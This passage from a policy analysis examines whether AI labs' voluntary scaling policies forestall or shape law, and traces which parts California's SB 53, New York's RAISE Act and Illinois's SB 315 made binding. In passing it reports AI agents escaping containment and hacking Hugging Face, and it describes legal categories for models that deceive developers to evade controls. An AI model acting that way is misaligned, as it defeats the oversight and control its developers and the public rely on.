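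In the second row, the voluntary rules prevented the law and left the public better off, with 65 instead of the 60 it would have had after paying for a campaign. Other numbers wouldn't leave the public worse off, because to prevent a campaign the companies must offer at least L − C, which is what the public would have got by fighting. A company that knows this will offer barely more than 60, but it can't offer less and still prevent a campaign. In this model forestalling never hurts the public, so critics who think it does in AI have to point to something the model leaves out.

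One omission is that the public may misjudge V. Suppose officials believe the voluntary rules are worth 65 when they are really worth 20. Nobody campaigns, and the public ends up with 20 instead of 60. This is the reassurance that the critics complained about. It also makes Campos's point about missing numbers matter in practice, because officials cannot check what a policy is worth if it never states the remaining risk.

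Fairly weak voluntary rules can also forestall a much better law, without anyone being deceived, because the people who campaign for the law receive only part of its benefit. An AI catastrophe would hurt nearly everybody, including people in other countries, but a few organisations do most of the lobbying. Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it costs 40. The campaigners pay the full cost but receive half of whatever the law adds. Without voluntary rules, their half is 50, so they campaign and the public as a whole nets 60. If voluntary rules already provide 30, the law adds only 70 and the campaigners' half is 35, so they don't campaign and the public is left with 30.

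Voluntary rules are also easier to withdraw than laws. In the example, a company that cut its rules from 65 to 50 would bring on a campaign, because a law would now add 50 at a cost of 40. That threat deters the company only while it lasts. If the political climate turns and the cost of a campaign rises to 60, rules worth 50 are again enough to prevent one. Companies adopted the first scaling policies when strict regulation looked most likely, and several weakened their promises to pause after the climate in Washington had changed. This timing fits the model, but it also fits Anthropic's own explanation, that a company that pauses alone loses too much ground to its rivals, so it doesn't show which is right.

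Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory, using membership in conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was. They found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation grew. This is good evidence that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it doesn't show that the restraint then prevented one. For AI, the comparable finding would be that companies strengthen their scaling policies when legislation seems likely, which both critics and advocates of those policies could accept.

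If a law eventually passes, the more likely harm is delay. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models regulators, activists and companies acting over time, and concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delay does more harm the faster the danger grows. Two lost years may be tolerable for a pollutant that builds up over decades, but they are much worse if Campos was right that dangerous models would arrive before legislators could catch up.

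### Experiments on voluntary programmes

This argument assumes that people lose interest in a law when companies act first. For a long time, scholars worried about companies crowding out regulation but rarely asked whether voluntary action changes what voters want, as Dana and Nadler (2019) point out in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. The most relevant experiments, in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, cover several environmental issues.

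Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules, respond when companies adopt a voluntary environmental programme. The conservation society Audubon helped them study the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

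That result should worry anyone who defends scaling policies by arguing that experts will see through weak ones. Activists and officials know more about the subject than most voters, yet they responded in the same direction. Malhotra writes in a 2019 summary for Stanford's business school that companies may exceed what the law requires to signal that they are solving the problem and that burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

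The finding about whole industries suggests that scaling policies did little to forestall regulation in September 2023, when only Anthropic had one, and more from May 2024, when sixteen companies promised in Seoul to adopt them. Advocates wanted the policies to spread because a practice that most companies share is easier to make compulsory, but their spread may also persuade officials that they need not act. However, several signatories did not keep the promise, which leaves a clear argument for a law to deal with them.

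The result may not apply directly to AI. The programmes concerned the environment, where people have decades of experience with both regulation and corporate promises. Officials who support a law in a survey also don't have to consider lobbyists, colleagues and a budget, as they would when voting in a legislature, and any of these might matter more than what a company has promised.

The experiments also test only one side of the inequality. A survey can show that people value a law less once companies have acted, which is the effect of a higher V. It would be much harder for a survey to show that legislators save time by borrowing a rule somebody has already tried, because they save that time while drafting and negotiating a bill. Survey evidence will therefore tend to favour the critics even if the advocates are right.

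Dana and Nadler also set out the rival hypothesis that public support for a law rises after companies adopt the practice it would require. Their examples of contested practices are sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. This resembles Christiano's hope that scaling policies would make serious precautions respectable. Both effects could occur together if voluntary action makes people more willing to require what companies already do and less interested in anything stricter. SB 53 would be an unsurprising result of that combination.

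*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) describes the research on voluntary corporate action and public support for regulation as small but growing. ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for such voluntary efforts. None of these studies is about AI commitments, but a direct test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could describe the same dangerous capability to several groups of legislative staff, tell some groups that the leading companies have scaling policies, and ask every group how far they would support a binding duty to stop. Another group could receive the policy text as a draft for a bill, which would also test the claim that scaling policies serve as prototypes for regulation.

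### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a long-running test case for how well voluntary rules work without enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of that decade the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and pollution codes that its members promised to follow. In the period researchers have studied most, the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

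In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than non-members of similar size and line of business, and they improved more slowly after joining. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will find it hard to regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

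In the model's terms, outsiders could easily have overestimated this V. King and Lenox measured pollution, so their study does not show that Responsible Care kept a law from passing. Responsible Care is also an imperfect comparison for scaling policies. It attracted the heavier polluters, whereas Anthropic, the first company to adopt a scaling policy, was more worried about catastrophic risk than most of its rivals. Anthropic also put its ASL-3 safeguards into operation at some cost, which is more than signing a code. The comparison fits better for companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published a policy without thresholds, or published nothing.

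King and Lenox could make their comparison only because Congress had passed a law in 1986, also in response to Bhopal, that required factories to report their toxic releases. Without those records, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on what the members reported about themselves. There are no comparable records of catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can yet compare developers with and without scaling policies in the same way.

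## Which parts of a scaling policy California's SB 53 made law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first scaling policy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. If scaling policies do serve as prototypes for regulation, this is the first American law where we would expect to find their parts.

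### Six things a law can take over

The six steps of codification are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a developer's policy promises that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will install filters that block such help before anyone uses the model. Each step would bind that developer differently:

1. Publish a policy. The developer must put the document on its website, so a company with a secret policy, or none, breaks the law.
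2. Follow it. A developer that releases the model without the filters it promised breaks the law.
3. Cover set topics. If the law lists biological weapons, the developer can't publish a policy that never mentions them.
4. Meet an outside minimum. A regulator decides how good the filters must be, for instance that specialists must fail to get past them in 200 hours of trying. A developer that promises 50 hours breaks the law even if it keeps its promise.
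5. Let outsiders check. An auditor whom the company does not control reads the test records and reports on whether the filters are in place.
6. Stop if safeguards are missing. The developer may not release the model, or may not go on training it, until the filters are ready, whatever its own policy allows.

A law can include a later step without all the earlier ones. For example, it can require audits without setting a minimum standard, in which case the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own policy. A duty to follow the policy requires the company to stop only if the policy still includes a promise to stop.

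### SB 1047 had all six

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a much more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. That bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Its text, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), contains all six steps in some form.

Before it began training, a developer would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", publish it with any necessary redactions, and make senior staff responsible for carrying it out as written. The protocol had to describe the company's tests, the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and how the protocol could be changed. It also had to be specific enough that a third party could easily tell whether the company had complied. The 2025 assessment found that vagueness on this point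 was the main fault in twelve companies' scaling policies.

The minimum standard set from outside the company was a duty to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with similarly powerful models.

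This comparison would have been an unusually direct way to turn scaling policies into law. The most careful companies' policies would have raised the standard for the others, and legislators would not have had to copy into law a threshold that might be out of date in a year. But if every company had a poor protocol, none would have looked poor by comparison. The bill would have made the comparison relevant but not conclusive, and it would have set up a Board of Frontier Models to approve state guidance on what developers should do.

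From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer would have had to publish a redacted audit report, give the Attorney General the full version on request, have a senior executive sign a yearly statement of compliance, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would also have required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's 2023 policy went further in one respect, because it committed the company to pause training itself. But Anthropic could rewrite that policy, which no company could have done with SB 1047.

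The penalties would have risen with the cost of training the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, about the minimum the bill covered, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to $30 million for a later one. Damages would have been additional.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. The message appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. His main complaint was that the vetoed bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security, as critics had said of scaling policies a year earlier.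 He also thought the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic uses, even when nobody was using it in a risky setting, and he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

These reasons don't explain much about the law he later signed. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so the same objection about small, dangerous models applies to it. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's general duty of care, its audits, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and most of its liability.

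### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom relied on a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in which it took no position on any bill and set out principles under the motto "trust but verify".

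Trust here means building on what companies already know and recognising their best safety practices. Frontier developers have the fullest information about their models, and the group drew a parallel with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. It therefore argued that the state should make developers publish what they know, under clear standards set by policymakers, and should have independent ways to verify their safety claims. The group considered voluntary disclosure inadequate because the industry had not yet settled on norms of transparency and was systematically opaque in important areas.

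In a passage on company policies that the committee's analysis quotes, the group identified a gap that SB 53 later closed. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. An employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy could therefore be unprotected, even if the breach was dangerous, because it may not have broken any law. The group suggested that legislators consider covering a broader range of activities than violations of law.

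Legislators did not follow all of the group's advice. The group cautioned against using company size to decide whom a law covers, since small developers can build influential and risky models, but SB 53 uses revenue. The group also put considerable weight on independent evaluation. In response, a July 2025 version of the bill required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which would give an auditing industry time to develop, according to the committee's July analysis. Legislators had removed the requirement by September, after the bill's opponents objected.

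### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, SB 53 covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights.

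A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or
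- escaped the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 is stricter here than Anthropic's 2023 policy because it requires companies to account for much smaller disasters.

A large developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
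- applying safeguards on the basis of those tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- revising the framework
- protecting model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
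- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

Most of these requirements would be familiar to anyone who had read a scaling policy. The list includes three of the five things METR wanted in a good policy in 2023, namely dangerous capability limits, protections and tests, but covers the other two much less. A company has to describe how it uses third parties, but it does not have to use any. It also does not have to explain what it will do if its protections lag behind its models' abilities, which is when METR wanted companies to pause. The closest requirement is that a company describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment.

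The law also leaves the content of each topic to the developer. According to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company covered by SB 53 can no longer leave out capability thresholds, as three of the twelve published policies did, but it can set them very high.

SB 53's biggest addition to a voluntary policy is the duty to follow the framework. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" what it has written, and failure to comply is a violation even if no one is harmed. If the testing deadline that Anthropic missed in the first year of its scaling policy had been part of a framework under SB 53, the Attorney General could have judged independently how much the lapse mattered.

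A large developer can change its framework without an official's approval, and SB 53 has no rule against weakening it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

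A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to satisfy its framework. It can be part of a system card, the document about a model's abilities and limits that several companies already published with each release.

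A separate rule covers models that stay inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the public learns about a model's risks only when the company releases the model. The group warned in its report that some dangers could arise earlier, in internal testing.

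Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only kind that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

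This had consequences within the first year. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under SB 1047, the company would have been more likely to report the hack to the state. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack may not have met that test either, but the test did not require a death or injury.

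SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

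These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group and removed protection for contractors. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts. That law now covers more, because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework. An engineer outside the safety team who reports such a breach should no longer fall into the gap that the working group described.

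Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" category, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under the law but face no fine under that clause for neglecting them.

### SB 53 beside the policies it drew on

In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already established publishing frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. This is better evidence that company policies influenced the law than similarity between the documents alone. The legislature added that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, and that mandatory reporting is therefore necessary. California's legislators thus treated uneven voluntary practice as a reason to pass a law, the opposite of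 what one would expect if voluntary rules had simply forestalled it.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic has a stake in the bill, but the comparison below mostly supports its claim.

| What SB 53 requires | Nearest match in scaling policies, 2023 to 2025 | Result |
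|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025 | Taken over |
| Follow it | Anthropic's own officer checked compliance and reported to the board | Taken over; the legal penalty is new |
| Define capability thresholds | Nine of the twelve policies did | Taken over; companies still choose the thresholds |
| Describe safeguards | Anthropic listed what an ASL-3 model needs, including filters and lengthy attacks by specialists | Topic taken over, specific safeguards left out |
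| Describe security for model weights | Anthropic aimed to keep out criminal and terrorist groups | Topic taken over, security standard left out |
| Review yearly and explain material changes within 30 days | Anthropic kept a public record of changes | Taken over; the deadline is new |
| Publish risk summaries with new models | Anthropic and others issued system cards | Taken over |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Anthropic barred staff from using an ASL-3 model until specialists had failed to misuse it | Reporting is new, the bar left out |
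| Report critical safety incidents | No government could demand a report under a company's policy | New |
| Protect employees who report dangers | A company's policy could give staff no right to sue | New |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | No outside penalty under a company's policy | New |
| No audit | METR wanted outsiders to be able to check that companies kept their promises | Left out |
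| No general duty to stop | Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development | Left out, unless the framework promises it |

The new duties in SB 53, which a voluntary policy could never have created, mostly require developers to report information to the state. Most of what the law left out is the demanding content of the scaling policies. A large developer only has to write something on the same subjects.

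SB 53 gives mixed support to the claim that scaling policies are prototypes for regulation. The best test of that claim was whether the law would include a duty to stop, and SB 53 has none of its own. Legislators found it easy to require the documents companies were already producing, as Karnofsky and others had predicted, but did not require the burdensome actions those documents promised.

### Where the law stands in late 2026

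Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave the public exposed, so California first makes companies produce evidence that it can use to write later rules. Their November 2026 report is a guide to carrying out this approach. They are not neutral, since Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report and Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, helped lead the group. But they think California still needs to get better at evaluating models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

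SB 53 has strong requirements that companies publish a policy and follow it, but compliance with the second has already been questioned. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had backed the bill, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not this broke the law, before SB 53 the complaint would only have been about a broken promise.

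SB 53 only partly makes the content of a scaling policy law. A company's framework must cover all ten topics the law sets, but Singer, Bateman and colleagues include how detailed it should be among the choices still shaping the law's implementation. Until someone decides, a company can cover a topic in a paragraph.

Outside checking is weaker than the motto suggests. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 only requires a company to keep its unredacted protocol, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see it on request. From 2027, the state will publish anonymous, aggregated yearly figures on incidents and whistleblower reports, so outsiders won't be able to tell which company had which problem. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which is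 at least a small step towards the expertise a regulator needs.

California has also passed two laws about auditors, summarised in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom companies may hire, and such an audit can count in a later lawsuit over harm. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets standards of independence for them from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. The earlier version of SB 53 put off audits until 2030 because there was no auditing industry, and these two laws may produce one.

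SB 53 sets no minimum standard that companies' own policies must meet, and Newsom now seems to want one. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans on 18 September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had escaped control, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Two months later the state published its recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. In the same announcement, Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing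 the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies, though SB 53 also lets companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

The governor who vetoed SB 1047 returned to its main ideas within a year of signing SB 53, which is some evidence against the fear that a weak first law uses up the political attention available for regulation. The incidents, which his office gives as a reason, probably prompted this more than anything disclosed under the law, since the law did not require a report of the best-known one. The recommendations are not yet law. A large developer in California must still publish a safety framework and follow it, but it decides for itself how dangerous a model has to be before it must stop.

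## What New York and Illinois changed

Newsom offered SB 53 to other states as a blueprint, and New York and Illinois have adopted most of it. New York used California's text to replace a stronger bill that its legislature had already passed. Illinois copied the text and added a requirement for yearly outside audits, which California's legislators had removed from their bill.

### The bill New York's legislature passed

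State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version that both chambers passed that June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did bar large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

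The bill's ban on deploying dangerous models covered use inside the company, except for training, development and evaluation. Developers also had to have "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, regardless of what was in their safety protocols, and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The bill included all six steps of codification except a check by outsiders.

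Gounardes's original bill required an annual independent audit, and so did the version of 3 June. The version of 9 June dropped that requirement, along with protections for employees and contractors who report dangers. The Senate passed that version three days later, according to the legislative history in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*.

The penalties had also changed. For a first violation, the bill the New York State Senate first printed allowed a penalty of up to 5% of what a company had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have risked $50 million for a first violation. The June version capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order that could have stopped a release.

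Opponents' most serious objection concerned the phrase "unreasonable risk". *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argued that the bill gave the Attorney General extraordinary discretion to decide what the phrase meant. The bill contained no number or test, and no agency had the power to write guidance, so a developer might have learned what the phrase meant only in court. But a judge would have made the final decision, and courts often have to decide what is reasonable. SB 1047 had addressed part of the problem by providing for a board to approve guidance.

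### What the governor put in its place

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, less than three months after SB 53 became law. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it because legislators had agreed to change it. The amendments were introduced on 6 January 2026 and she signed them on 27 March, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

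The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the whole June text with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and instead requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. It also replaced the duty to have appropriate safeguards with a duty to describe how the company applies safeguards.

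Removing the duty was an odd way to fix a lack of specificity, since legislators could have defined "unreasonable risk" or told a regulator to define it. The new text is more specific about what a company must write down but requires less of its conduct. The amendments include a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they impose no general duty to take it.

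New York also adopted, in nearly the same words, SB 53's finding that publishing frontier AI frameworks was already an industry best practice. The June bill had no such finding and set a safety standard without first citing what companies were doing.

Penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the provision for injunctions was removed. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, so internal use no longer counts.

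New York went further than California on reporting by giving developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Both states set a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. But New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident. California decided that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not have to be reported, so a similar case would probably not have to be reported in New York either. The June bill would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

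The amendments also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to carry out the act. Large developers share the office's costs. They must file a statement naming their main owners and contacts and renew it every two years. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The final act does therefore contain a ban, but it applies to companies without a current statement rather than to those with weak safeguards.

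The office's power to write rules may matter more in the long run than the size of the fines. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Hochul thought the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". The office probably could not do this without a new law. It may adopt rules to implement the act, but the additional requirements the act expressly allows concern reporting and publication, and a company could argue that a kill switch is neither.

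The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its office, now called DIGIT, has opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is not yet clear how strictly the office or the unit will interpret a company's framework.

New York's change is the best evidence so far that a weak template can limit how strict later laws are. Both chambers had voted to forbid unreasonably risky releases before any state had a law on frontier AI. By the time the governor decided on the bill, another large state had accepted a milder text, and that text replaced the ban. The episode also complicates the premise that legislators prefer to require what companies already do, since New York's legislators had been willing to go further.

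The evidence falls short of proof because the similar wording shows where the replacement came from, but not what Hochul would have accepted without California's text. If she would have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 when there was no milder law to copy, California's text gave New York a law it would not have had. If she would have signed the June bill, or settled for a narrower ban, New York lost a duty to stop because of California's text. Her complaint about specificity suggests that she would have wanted changes anyway.

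### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act repeats the definitions in California's and New York's laws, and the framework it requires must cover the same ten topics. It takes the 72-hour deadline, the registration duty and the penalties from New York, and the whistleblower rules from California. It also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating frontier models.

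Most of this takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor begin a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits.

Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier safety. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a summary. State officials can also request the report, but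 the act still allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security. Gounardes's original bill would have given New York's Attorney General the full version.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the act. That section requires the company to write a framework covering the ten topics, follow it, review it yearly, publish risk summaries with new models, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Incident reports and the treatment of whistleblowers fall under other sections, so the audit need not cover them.

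Suppose a company's framework promises that specialists will attack its biological filters for 50 hours before each release. If the logs record only 30 hours, the auditor must describe the deviation if it is material, and the Attorney General can sue. A company that logs 50 hours has kept its promise, even if the auditor thinks nobody should trust such filters after fewer than 200 hours. The auditor may recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but the act does not require an assessment of whether the safeguards are good enough.

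That question could still come up if the company's own framework includes it. Illinois lets the company choose what to promise. A promise to release a model only when its safeguards make catastrophe very unlikely gives the auditor something substantive to judge, unlike a promise of a fixed number of hours.

The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one in Gounardes's original New York bill, but it would cover much less. Both call for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". In the New York bill, that section banned unreasonably risky releases and required appropriate safeguards, so an auditor would have had to consider whether the safeguards were adequate. In Illinois, the section mainly requires the company to write a framework, follow it and report on it.

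### Practice made law, or something new

One can see the Illinois audit as a scaling policy's mechanism becoming law. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy promised that an outside party would review, about once a year, whether the company had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would not cover substantive outcomes, and Illinois's audit has nearly the same scope. On this reading, the audit supports the prototype claim, because a company committed itself to a mechanism and a legislature then made it compulsory for that company's competitors as well. The law also added rules on independence and access, a duty to publish, and a fine for skipping the audit, which a voluntary promise could not do.

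Judging by its wording, Illinois's audit clause seems to have come from earlier bills, including ones that failed or lost their audits, and legislators could have written it even if Anthropic had promised nothing. Like Gounardes's original bill, it gives new large developers a 90-day grace period, calls for an assessment of the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff and requires the lead auditor's signature. Both also require the company to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. SB 1047 had called for yearly audits in 2024.

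There was also little auditing practice to copy. Karnofsky found independent reviewers hard to recruit, and California's draft had delayed audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. Illinois gave that industry until 2028. A legislature that would only require what companies had already shown to be feasible would probably have waited. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit as part of a wider shift from companies' own reports towards independent verification.

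The second reading better fits the evidence on where the audit came from and how it binds companies, but the auditor still checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which fits the first. This is at most a partial success for the prototype claim. The law requires a stronger form of the kind of review Anthropic had promised, but there is little sign that Anthropic's promise caused the requirement.

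The independence rules also leave part of Karnofsky's problem unsolved, because Anthropic's staff still have ties to the nonprofits best able to review the company. Illinois forbids financial interests between a company and its auditor, but a future donation from an employee may not count as one. The auditor must, however, disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and how it manages them. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

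### One template in three states

New York and Illinois use SB 53's thresholds for what counts as a frontier model, a large developer (over $500 million in annual revenue) and a catastrophic risk. Their laws differ from it mostly in reporting, penalties and administration.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
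| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

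These laws could create a de facto national standard, a rule that companies follow across the country because a few important states require it. A developer is unlikely to write three frameworks on the same ten topics, and it cannot easily keep an online model out of New York. It will probably publish one document and prepare to report incidents within 72 hours wherever they happen.

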